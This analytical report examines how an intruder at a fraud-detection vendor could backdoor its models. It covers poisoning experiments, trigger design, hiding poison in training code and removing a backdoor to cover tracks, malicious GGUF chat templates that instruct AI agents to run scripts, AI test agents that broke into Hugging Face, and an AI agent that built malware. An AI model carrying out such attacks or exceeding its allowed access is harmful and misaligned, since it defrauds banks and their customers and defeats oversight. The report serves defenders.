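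In a 2023 study, Pleiter and colleagues attacked three neural networks based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, adapted for tables. They used a wider range of data, covering forests, particle physics, astronomy and loans, but not fraud. Almost every attack had a success rate close to 100 per cent, often with well under 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Some of these attacks used triggers with values outside the normal range, which anyone inspecting the data could spot. Triggers made of common values required poisoning up to 3 per cent of the data. Most of the attacks also worked on XGBoost.

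In another version of the attack, Pleiter and colleagues left every label correct and changed only the feature values of records that already had the label the attacker wanted. The attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most experiments, although it needed about twice as many altered records on the loan and particle-physics data. A fraud vendor that compared only its stored labels with the ones the banks originally sent would miss this attack, so it would have to compare the feature values too.

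All three CatBack authors also worked on the 2023 study, so these results are not independent of CatBack's. They also do not always carry over to new data. When Tajalli and colleagues tried the older attack on US census records, it succeeded only 2 to 19 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

### Changing a finished model

In all the experiments so far, the researchers trained a model from scratch on poisoned data. An intruder who reached the vendor's model store would find a model that was already trained. *DeepPayload* showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a trained neural network. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) added a backdoor to trained boosted trees and then removed it.

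Their software, which they did not build for attacks, updates a trained model without fully retraining it when records arrive or someone asks for records to be deleted. For each new batch, it checks whether each yes-or-no test in the existing trees is still among the best choices, and rebuilds only the branches below those that are not. The number of trees stays the same. Adding another 0.1 per cent to a training set of 5.5 million records took about 27 seconds, against 177 seconds for full training.

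Lin and colleagues used a backdoor to check whether the model had learned or forgotten a batch. They added records with a trigger, measured the attack success rate, deleted the records and measured it again.

| Data | Success rate before | After adding the backdoor | After removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Optdigits) | 8.91% | 100% | 9.69% |
| Handwritten digits (Pendigits) | 3.97% | 100% | 5.55% |
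| Letters | 1.38% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Forest cover | 47.83% | 100% | 51.71% |

Clean accuracy never changed by more than half a percentage point. The starting figure matters again for the forest data, where the clean model already "succeeded" on almost half the test records because Lin and colleagues counted every record, including those that truly belonged to the attacker's chosen class. Without the first column, a reader might attribute the whole 100 per cent to the backdoor.

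For a fraud vendor, the experiment means that a boosted-tree model can gain a backdoor after training and lose it later with little visible change in accuracy. An intruder could use the backdoor and then remove the evidence this way. The vendor could use the same technique to clean a model, but only if it knew which records to delete. The method also depends on statistics that the team's own software saves during training, so the result does not show that an intruder could do this to any boosted-tree file. None of the four datasets concerned fraud.

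Ordinary retraining may weaken a backdoor even if nobody knows it is there. Tajalli and colleagues simulated a change in the data over time, as happens when customers alter their habits, and retrained two neural networks on the changed data. On the census and forest data, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 19 and 24 per cent in one network but stayed above 91 per cent in the other. They did not repeat this test with card data or boosted trees, so a vendor cannot rely on regular updates to remove a backdoor.

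### What is easier from inside the vendor?

Kühlem and colleagues judged the risk from outsiders to be fairly low in their insurance examples because they would face several practical obstacles. They said attacks can be "comparably easy" for insiders with access to the models and training data, but did not test this separately. An intruder who has taken over the vendor's systems has much the same access as a dishonest employee.

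An outsider's biggest obstacle is probably getting records into the training data. Insurers store this data securely, and a false claim may never become a training example. An outsider might have to work through a dishonest broker or a poorly protected local branch. Someone with write access to the vendor's training data can add records directly.

An outsider also does not know how the company prepares its data. If it deletes duplicate records, only one of 200 identical claims remains. If it drops a feature that is part of the pattern, the trigger may stop working. The vendor's staff, or an intruder who has copied its code, can read in the code how each value is processed.

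An outsider also usually can't tell how many records are enough, or whether the attack has worked. An attacker inside the vendor could train a trial model, measure its success rate and clean accuracy, and try again before releasing anything. This may be the most important advantage, because it makes the published failures less reassuring. An attacker who can keep trying in private could reasonably choose a method that fails on two models out of three, even though it would be a poor choice for someone with a single attempt.

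Large numbers of odd records might still attract attention, but an insider does not have to leave any. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered part of the code used to train image and text models so that it created poisoned examples during training and never wrote them to the stored data. Inspecting that data would not have revealed the attack, but a careful review of the code could have. They assumed the attacker could see neither the data nor the finished model, and so could not adjust the attack. An intruder who controls the vendor's training system has an easier task.

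Even an insider has to get the trigger into the fraudulent payment or claim. Kühlem and colleagues point out that a customer cannot freely change an age or a home city, and that a false statement can invalidate an insurance contract. A card thief can choose the amount, the time and often the shop, but cannot change the stolen card's history. An attacker who knows exactly how the vendor computes its features could more easily choose a trigger that real payments can contain.

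An attacker inside the vendor could test the backdoored model many times and still not know how a particular bank would treat the first real payment, because the attacker does not control that bank's threshold and rules.

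## Has it happened?

When Edward Kiledjian wrote *Outsourced Intelligence* in February 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately backdooring a vendor's decision model in live use. He gave two examples of the kind of attack that had not been confirmed: a hosted credit-scoring model that secretly approves fraudulent loans, and an insurance claims model that misjudges claims because of a planted trigger. Fraud detection is among the outsourced decisions he discusses.

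His statement is one writer's reading of public reports, and it is now ten months old. Several incidents from around that time and later resemble part of the attack. Thieves have copied data from companies that serve banks, criminals have put malicious files on public model hubs, and researchers have built new backdoors for language models. None of the public accounts describes an altered fraud model.

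To confirm a case, investigators would have to show that someone had changed the model or its training data, that payments with the trigger got lower scores as a result, and that the change was deliberate. Kiledjian imagines a system that approves 87 per cent of applications in one quarter and 79 per cent in the next. An attacker could have caused the fall, but so could a weaker economy or a different group of applicants.

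### Thefts from banks' suppliers

IDScan.net, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops, banks and other businesses. On 1 September 2026, Krebs (2026), in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, reported that a criminal website called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, apparently taken from IDScan. An empty search on the site returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 170 million records, which fits the total the sellers advertised for all document types. Krebs also found the licences of nine friends and relatives, all of whom confirmed they had been travelling on or near the dates of their scans.

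The number of people involved seems to be much smaller. IDScan gave the attorney general of Illinois a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) gives the lower figure. If both the company and the sellers are right, Nexus held an average of at least ten licence records per person. Repeat visits to the same shops might explain some of that, but IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate.

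The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, but IDScan said the intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026. Krebs's own scan, from June 2025, fits both accounts, because thieves who arrived in April 2026 could have copied a scan that IDScan had stored the year before.

Whittaker describes a theft of personal information and document images, as does Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*. Neither mentions a change to IDScan's software or models. After the breach, IDScan restricted or shut down some of the interfaces that other programs, including its clients' systems, use to reach its data. Whittaker thinks this may be a clue to how the thieves got in. If they used those interfaces, they could have copied millions of records without reaching the systems that build and release software.

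SitusAMC, which supplies technology and services to real-estate lenders, learned of a break-in on 12 November 2025. According to SitusAMC's *Data Breach* (2025), the break-in compromised accounting records and legal agreements connected with its clients, and possibly data about the clients' customers. Bloomberg's *Banks, FBI Assessing Hack of Real Estate Finance Tech Vendor* (2025) reported that major US banks and mortgage lenders were still working out on 23 November whether the breach affected them. Here too, the known harm is exposed data, and the company's statement doesn't mention an altered model.

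FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, warned its members about "fourth-party" risk from SitusAMC. A brokerage with no SitusAMC contract might still be affected because its bank had one. Similarly, a small bank that gets its fraud scores through a payment network might not learn of a break-in at the company that built the model until the network told it.

Both thefts are good evidence that criminals can break into a company that many financial firms depend on. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, concluded that relying on a few vendors to serve a whole industry is dangerous. But neither company's main business is scoring payments, and copying data requires less access than changing a product. An intruder who can read every record in a database may be unable to alter the stored models or publish an update.

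### Malicious files on public model hubs

Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a website where people share trained models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The number of victims may be lower than the title states, because one person can download a file more than once.

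All five were language models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights (its learned numbers) and a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Two accounts had misused the format in different ways.

The owner of an account called Mir2k attached a Windows program for controlling someone else's computer to the end of two model files. The software that loads a model never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally. Days later, the owner changed the chat templates so that the models would output text asking users to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who checked the original template would have found nothing wrong.

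The other account, timdedid, hid its attack in the templates of three models. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake instruction telling any AI agent that could run commands on the computer to download and run a script. This works much like a backdoor, since it has a trigger and a hidden behaviour. But anyone who opens the template can read the instruction, and replacing the template removes it. Düzgün published a free tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. In a fraud product, the nearest equivalent would be tampering with the code around the model, such as the code that computes its features.

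Five malicious models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This rate doesn't measure how many models have backdoors, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and would miss a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malicious code in a model file from behaviour the model has learned.

The security company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, as Düzgün acknowledges. Criminals used the method in real attacks within about 16 months, which is a reason to take laboratory results on fraud models seriously. However, a fraud vendor's release pipeline is much harder to reach than a website where anyone can open an account.

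By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by matching its fingerprint to the one Düzgün had published.

Another case that month involved a fake model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security firm JFrog found files that an account had published on 24 November, presented as a small version of Llama, Meta's language model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and other login details. An AI agent had built the fake model and tested it on its own machine, and the test sent the agent's own access key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account,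 under a new name, published a second fake, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

Commercial fraud models do not normally reach banks through public hubs, so the risk from hubs is more indirect. If a developer at a fraud vendor tried out a malicious model from one on a work computer, the attacker could steal the developer's login and perhaps use it to enter the release pipeline, much as happened at 3CX.

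In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR examined the incident in August. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It later reported finding no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped, though *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that this does not prove the agents lacked the access to make one. Hugging Face checked for alterations as well as theft, and a fraud-detection vendor's clients would need it to do the same after a break-in.

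### Backdoors in language models

Security researchers published several works on backdoored language models in the autumn of 2026. In October Pillar Security drew attention to BadEngram, a backdoor in models whose weights anyone can download (The Datatech Times, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*, 2026). On 12 November *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Four days later CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage method for detecting one type of backdoored model before deployment. LoRA adapts a large neural network with little computation by training a small add-on, which people can share as a separate file.

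In both these studies and the fraud scenario, a company is vulnerable because it accepts a model or dataset that somebody else made. The hidden behaviour may be in the weights, which ordinary security tools don't check. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, published by Trend Micro, which sells security products, calls such backdoors nearly impossible to find by conventional scanning or reverse engineering.

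The number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model is a poor guide to the number needed for a fraud-detection model. Kiledjian cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 250 malicious documents, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data, were enough to backdoor a language model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions a study of code models that needed only about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. AISLE concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. Yet some of the vehicle-insurance attacks by Kühlem and colleagues failed even with 1,000 added claims. A long document also gives a large language model far more to learn from than one row of a table gives a small fraud model.

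A backdoor in a coding agent's model could let an attacker take over a computer, because the agent can run commands, while a backdoor in a fraud model can only change a score. A language model's trigger is also easier to deliver, since an attacker can type a phrase into a chat or hide it in a document.

Defences for language models may not help much either. According to Kiledjian, the warning signs that Microsoft's researchers reported include unusual patterns of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate the words in a text to each other. Gradient-boosted trees have no attention mechanism to examine. They also don't use LoRA add-ons, so CrowdStrike's method doesn't directly apply to them. A vendor whose fraud model is a transformer would have a better chance of adapting this work.

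### Why are there no confirmed cases?

A lack of reports is good evidence that attacks are rare only if someone would probably have discovered and announced them. Suppose that $n$ attacks have taken place and that each had the same independent chance $p$ of becoming public. The chance that none of them did is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each attack had a 50 per cent chance of becoming known, ten attacks would all stay unknown about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the chance were 5 per cent, they would all stay unknown about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real chance for backdoored fraud models.

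The most likely reason for the absence of cases involving ordinary criminals is that they have easier ways to make money. The sellers on Nexus could sell each licence as soon as they had copied it. A backdoor would have earned them nothing until banks had installed the altered model and fraudulent payments had gone through. Some criminals don't need to break in. Kiledjian recalls that a finance worker in Hong Kong sent US$25 million to fraudsters in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes, realistic computer-made imitations of real people.

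This explanation is weaker for governments, which may not want quick money. Kiledjian points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that kept access to US critical infrastructure for up to five years, and suggests that a similar group could plant a backdoor in a model and save it for later. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that such groups are patient, but not that they are interested in fraud models.

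To test whether attackers prefer theft to tampering, investigators would need cases in which an intruder could have altered a model but did not. They would have to show that the intruder had write access to the training data or the model store, then compare the released models with trusted copies. Several such cases in which the intruder also stole data would support the idea. IDScan and SitusAMC do not yet count, because the public accounts do not show whether the intruders could have changed anything.

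Known crimes are also a biased sample. Krebs learned of the IDScan theft because the sellers advertised on a criminal forum and offered his own licence as a free sample. IDScan learned of it at about the same time, partly from the FBI, although by its own account the intruders had been in its systems for five months. People who sell stolen data have to tell buyers about it, but a thief with a working backdoor has a strong reason to keep it secret. Theft would therefore dominate the public record even if tampering were fairly common.

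A backdoor could also go unnoticed because its effects look like ordinary errors. The invented bank from the earlier example catches 600 of 1,000 frauds a day. If a thief used a backdoor to put through 20 more frauds, the bank would catch 600 of 1,020, and its recall would fall from 60 to 58.8 per cent. A new method of fraud could easily cause a drop of that size, so the bank would have little reason to suspect the model.

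Banks and vendors could look for past cases by running old, confirmed frauds through several versions of the model. A group of frauds that shared an odd combination of values and got low scores from only one version would be worth investigating. Finding even one backdoor that had worked for months would be strong evidence that others had escaped notice. Repeated searches that found nothing would weaken the case for hidden attacks but not rule them out, because poisoned records still in the training data could affect every version alike.

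Some victims may know their model was altered and not disclose it. IDScan posted a notice of its breach on 4 September with an instruction that kept search engines from listing the page, according to Smalley. Pape (2026) reported in *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale* that the company also removed web pages naming its bank and credit-union integrations. These steps did not keep the breach secret, since Krebs had already written about it and IDScan notified state authorities. However, an altered model might expose no personal data and so might not require such notice. Kiledjian advises clients to write a duty to report model tampering into their contracts, because a duty to report data breaches may not cover it.

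An incident is harder to keep secret when many clients are involved. SitusAMC sent letters to its customers on a Saturday, and by Sunday Bloomberg was reporting on the banks' response. A vendor that had to ask hundreds of banks to delete a backdoored model could hardly avoid explaining why. If the vendor hosted the model itself, it could restore a clean version and its clients might never find out. Concealment could therefore account for a few missing cases, mostly at hosted services, but probably not for a large number across the industry. Confidential reports to regulators, insurance claims or testimony from former employees could reveal whether vendors have already handled such cases privately.

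## Is this an attack on AI or an ordinary cyber-attack?

In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Wall Street Journal reported experts' fears that banks' growing use of AI made them easier targets for Russian cyber-attacks. Its reporter Richard Vanderford explained why in the podcast *Banks’ Use of A.I. Raises Risk of Cyberattacks by Russia, Experts Say* (2022). Most of the fears concerned false data. Attackers might flood a lending model with fake loan applications, or fool a trading system by spreading takeover rumours online.

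Tim Sloane, of the research firm Mercator Advisory Group, replied on 22 March that he thought attackers were more likely to infiltrate an AI fraud-detection company and send a trojan model to its endpoints. He acknowledged that this "could be catastrophic", but called it "a traditional cyber-attack", not an AI-based one.

If Sloane is right, a bank can leave the problem to its existing cybersecurity team, but otherwise that team may be looking for the wrong signs.

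### Sloane's argument

Sloane predicts that attackers would choose to break into a supplier, and he gives three reasons. Card payments follow a strict format, so attackers are unlikely to falsify them on a large scale. Breaking into a supplier uses skills that attackers already have. The break-in also does the most damage "downstream", among the supplier's clients. Only the second reason is relevant to whether the attack is a traditional one.

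Card messages do follow a fixed format, but this does not rule out a backdoor trigger. An international standard sets which fields a message contains and what kind of value each may hold, and a bank's software can reject a message that breaks these rules. But the software does not reject a message merely because its combination of values is odd. Three fields with 100 permitted values each allow a million valid combinations, and a trigger could be one of them. In *Outsourced Intelligence*, Kiledjian suggests that triggers might be time windows, transaction types or narrow groups of customers, all of which occur in well-formed data.

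A fraudster only needs to make a few payments that contain the trigger, and doesn't have to falsify payments on a large scale or alter anyone else's. The payment format restricts the attacker somewhat. Someone attacking an image model can add almost any pattern of pixels, whereas a card thief has to work with the fields in the payment message.

Outside card payments, the premise is weaker. SC World's *Russian state hackers attempted to block Ukrainians from opening US bank accounts* quotes Rachel Wilson, a head of cybersecurity at Morgan Stanley, about the month in which Sloane wrote. For two weeks, she said, 95 per cent of the accounts opened at major US banks were fraudulent, compared with a usual 30 to 40 per cent of online sign-ups. Many came from Russian state hackers who wanted to stop Ukrainian refugees from moving their money. The hackers submitted false applications in bulk, although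 they were trying to overwhelm the banks rather than poison a model.

Sloane also argued that false data good enough to deceive a model would probably deceive a human. That argument doesn't apply to a backdoor, because analysts normally don't see payments with low scores.

The evidence for the skills premise is strong for the break-in itself. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. One entry, *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), covers tampering with software before it reaches the user. It lists groups that have used this method, including the state-backed groups behind the SolarWinds and 3CX attacks and two criminal gangs that attack for profit, FIN7 and Cobalt Group.

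But those groups delivered malicious software. Their record is not evidence that they could retrain a fraud model to pass one rare kind of payment and still score the rest correctly. Even with full access to their own data and models, Kühlem and colleagues failed in most of their attempts to backdoor a vehicle-insurance model.

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the security researcher Bruce Schneier compared research on machine-learning security to the study of code-breaking in the 1990s. Academics at the time published many mathematical attacks on ciphers, but real intruders usually found it easier to exploit a flaw in the surrounding software instead. Similarly, an intruder at a fraud-detection vendor might alter the code that computes the model's features instead of backdooring the model.

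The damage premise is flawed because an attacker can reach many customers through a vendor without harming all of them. The SolarWinds intruders went on to compromise only a small fraction of the customers who could have received the altered software. A thief with a backdoored fraud model would likewise have to make fraudulent payments at each bank to cause losses there. "Maximum damage" better describes the goal of an attacker who wants to disrupt payments everywhere at once. Such an attack was a reasonable worry in March 2022.

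Sloane did not specify what his trojan model would do. If it gave every payment a wrong score, the attacker would need almost no knowledge of machine learning, and "traditional cyber-attack" would be a fair description. That description fits less well if the malicious behaviour is hidden and the model gives wrong scores only to payments the attacker has chosen.

### Is machine-learning security a separate field?

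Some of the Journal's experts thought banks were neglecting a new kind of weakness. Andrew Burt, a former policy adviser to the head of the FBI's cyber division, called AI vulnerabilities "significant and very widely overlooked", according to Gizmodo's *Banks Using AI Are Ripe for Russian Sabotage*. Another expert, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, described machine-learning security as a "novel" field, according to Gizmodo. Gupta said that adding machine learning to software creates new ways to corrupt its behaviour. The Journal wrote that "the protection of machine learning remains in its infancy", as quoted in RMA's *Cyber Attack Warnings Increase; AI Models at Risk*.

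Sloane could accept most of this, since a weakness can be new and neglected without being the one attackers prefer. In a longer version of the article, published in 2026, Sloane grants that AI "introduces new attack surfaces" but maintains that many of the greatest threats come from traditional attacks on the systems around it.

Kiledjian disagrees with Sloane more directly, because he is writing about the same event, a break-in at a vendor. He argues that this attack compromises decisions, unlike a traditional supply-chain attack, which compromises code. The attacker may not need to enter the client's network, steal its passwords or get past its security tools.

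That is true of the bank, but somebody still has to do those things at the vendor. The vendor therefore suffers an ordinary intrusion, which fits Sloane's description. The bank suffers bad decisions from software that otherwise works as designed, which fits Kiledjian's.

Kiledjian says scale, monoculture (many firms relying on similar models) and persistence make such attacks riskier. The first two matter, but ordinary software shares them. For example, thousands of organisations ran the same Orion program.

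Persistence is more likely to be a real difference. A software company can usually fix a flaw once it finds the faulty lines, whereas a backdoor in a model may survive later updates. Gizmodo cites a similar 2020 warning from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that developers cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities the way they patch other software. But that warning best fits weaknesses that a whole type of model shares. If an intruder has planted a backdoor in one finished fraud model, the vendor may be able to restore a clean version, as it would with a program. Repair becomes a machine-learning problem when the intruder has poisoned the training data, because the vendor must then find the bad records and retrain the model.

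### The attack step by step

MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Both catalogues sort attackers' methods, or techniques, by their immediate purpose, or tactic. ATLAS labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Realized" means real attackers have used it, and "Demonstrated" lies between the two.

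| Step | What happens | Conventional or machine learning? | Closest MITRE entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The intruder logs in to the vendor's network with a stolen account | Conventional | Both catalogues: Valid Accounts (Realized) |
| Movement | The intruder reaches the training data, model store or build system | Conventional, apart from recognising which files matter | Both catalogues: Lateral Movement |
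| Alteration | The intruder plants the backdoor | Machine learning | ATLAS: Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) |
| Delivery | The vendor signs and ships the model | Conventional | ATT&CK: Compromise Software Supply Chain; ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise (Realized) |
| Use | A fraudster makes a payment that contains the trigger | Ordinary fraud, planned with knowledge of the model's features | ATLAS: Insert Backdoor Trigger (Demonstrated) |
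| Discovery | Someone notices the intruder or the altered scores | Conventional for the intruder, machine learning for the scores | None; the catalogues list attackers' actions |
| Repair | The vendor removes the intruder and replaces the model | Conventional, unless the training data are poisoned | None |

Most of the attack is conventional. In the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's framework for conventional cyber-attacks. The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning the model. A case study that Trend Micro contributed to ATLAS also combines conventional and AI-specific steps. It follows a supply-chain compromise in cloud and container systems to the point where it could poison a model's development pipeline.

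ATLAS's evidence labels divide the attack in a similar place. It rates hiding malware in a model file as Realized, but altering the model's weights only as Demonstrated. This matches the public record, which contains malicious model files but no confirmed case of a backdoored fraud model. ATLAS also rates data poisoning as Realized, but that entry covers everything from planting backdoors to making a model generally worse, so the label doesn't show that anyone has used poisoning to plant a backdoor.

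Neither catalogue quite fits a commercial fraud model. The ATLAS entry for compromised models mainly covers open-source models that companies download and adapt. Its entry for triggers describes a "perceptual" trigger, such as a mark on an image, rather than a combination of payment values. A security team that searched ATLAS for its situation could easily overlook both entries.

The choice of catalogue affects detection. For a compromised software update, MITRE advises defenders to watch for an installer that changes program files, starts unexpected processes and then contacts unfamiliar servers. That advice would suit attacks like those on SolarWinds or LiteLLM, but the same monitoring would not flag an update that changed only the model's weights.

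MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, matches attacks to defences through the digital objects they both involve, such as files or network traffic. It cannot yet do this for compromised models, because MITRE lists no such objects for them in *Model*. MITRE invites readers to contribute some.

The boundary between the catalogues is changing. ATT&CK's 13 October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI, as well as an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

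### Existing capabilities in 2026

Sloane was writing about human attackers when he said they would rely on "existing capabilities", but AI systems can now carry out much of an intrusion themselves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

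*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test that resembles the early steps of an attack on a fraud vendor. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to take control of the Windows machines in the research division of a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

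A real vendor would be harder to attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test network also had automated protection but no staff responding to alarms. The lack of staff matters most for a backdoor, because the intruder has to stay unnoticed until the altered model ships and for as long afterwards as the fraud continues. AISI measured whether the models could get in and take control, but not whether they could stay hidden for months.

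Records of misuse suggest that criminals were using AI mainly for preparation until early 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March. Of these, 69 per cent had used its Claude models to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5 per cent had used them to move through a victim's network. But the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

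Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and its score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded. However, some AI-assisted attacks have succeeded. VentureBeat cites a Bloomberg report that a few Russian-speaking hackers got through over 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks with help from commercial AI products.

By contrast, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial that gave 157 people, half of them with AI tools, a series of hacking challenges. The tools generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much weaker than the ones AISI tested, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could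 do now. It may be a better guide to the obstacle posed by refusals. Half of the participants with AI had some requests refused, whereas AISI removed that obstacle from its own test.

None of these studies measured whether AI can help someone plant a backdoor in a fraud model. But planting one mostly involves writing training code, running experiments and comparing results, which AI agents already do for legitimate developers. A vendor would be unwise to assume that a lack of machine-learning knowledge would stop an intruder who reached the model store.

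This weakens Sloane's case for classing the attack as traditional, which rested partly on the skills it required. If an AI system can supply both the hacking and the data science, the attacker's skills no longer distinguish a traditional cyber-attack from an attack on AI, though what the defenders have to inspect still does.

### Who should defend against it?

Preventing the attack is mostly the job of the vendor's security staff. Unless the culprit is an employee, every version of the attack begins with a break-in, and the usual protections against stolen logins and unauthorised changes work whether the intruder wants to steal customer data or plant a backdoor. Sloane's view is more useful here, because a vendor that spent its money on backdoor research and left its build system exposed would have its priorities wrong.

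After a break-in, security staff need help from the people who build the models. An investigator can establish that an intruder opened the training database, but it takes someone who knows the data to decide whether 200 changed records are a correction or an attempt at poisoning.

At the bank, the security team and the fraud team could both do their jobs well and still miss the attack. The security team would see an update with a valid signature and no suspicious network traffic. The fraud team would see a few more missed frauds and might reasonably blame a new criminal method.

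The bank can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the teams will tell each other. The security team should tell the fraud team about any break-in at the vendor, even one that exposed no customer data. In return, the fraud team should report any group of missed frauds that share unusual values and began after a model update.

Governments have started to treat AI supply-chain security separately from software supply-chain security. In March 2026, US agencies including the NSA and the FBI, with foreign partners, published guidance on AI supply-chain risks. PurpleSec's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* calls it the first joint federal guidance to make this distinction, although PurpleSec sells security services and has a commercial interest in the distinction.

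The classification also affects what a bank accepts as proof that its vendor is safe. Many suppliers offer a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. Kiledjian warns that these reports may not cover the integrity of models unless the vendor and auditor explicitly include it. A bank that treats the whole risk as ordinary cyber-security could receive a clean report and not realise that nobody had examined the model.

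## Would a client's tests find the backdoor?

Before a bank starts using a new version of a fraud model, it normally runs an acceptance test, in which it runs the new version on past transactions with known outcomes and compares the results with the old version's. Staff check recall, the number of false alarms, and score stability (whether about the same share of payments falls in each score range as before). These checks measure the model's performance on ordinary payments, which a backdoored model also scores accurately.

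In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier and tests it on a random sample of applications. They point out that this test measures accuracy well but misses wrong decisions on rare inputs.

### A test on a million payments

Suppose a bank ten times the size of the earlier invented one handles 10 million payments a day. Of these, 10,000 are fraudulent, and the model catches 70 per cent of them. The vendor's next update contains a backdoor whose trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary payment in 50 million. If the bank tests the update on one million past payments, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is

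$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.02,$$

or 2 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the bank would have to draw about 150 million payments at random, equal to 15 days of its traffic.

Even 2 per cent overstates the chance of finding the backdoor, because the bank would also have to notice the trigger's effect. Only one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, so a chance trigger would almost always fall on an honest payment, where a low score is correct. If the trigger is no more common among frauds than among other payments, a fraud containing it would occur by chance once in 50 billion payments, which is once in nearly 14 years at this bank.

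Now suppose thieves start to put through 300 frauds a day that carry the trigger. The model still catches 7,000 frauds, but out of 10,300, so recall falls from 70 to 68 per cent. Chance alone moves daily recall by only about half a percentage point, so a careful analyst could tell that the fall was real. But the analyst would see it only when the chargebacks arrived, and might still blame a new method of fraud. The attack would be even harder to detect from score stability, since 300 payments are 0.003 per cent of the day's traffic.

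### What do backdoor detectors need?

Researchers have developed many methods for finding backdoors, but most need data or access that a bank does not have. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a buyer in much the same position as a fraud vendor's client. The buyer has one finished model, a few clean samples and no training data, and can run the model but not look inside it. The paper names only two earlier techniques that work under all these limits.

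| Method | What it needs | Does a client have it? | Does it work on boosted trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger from the model's internal workings | A readable model and some clean data | Only with an unlocked copy | No, because the search relies on smooth changes in the output |
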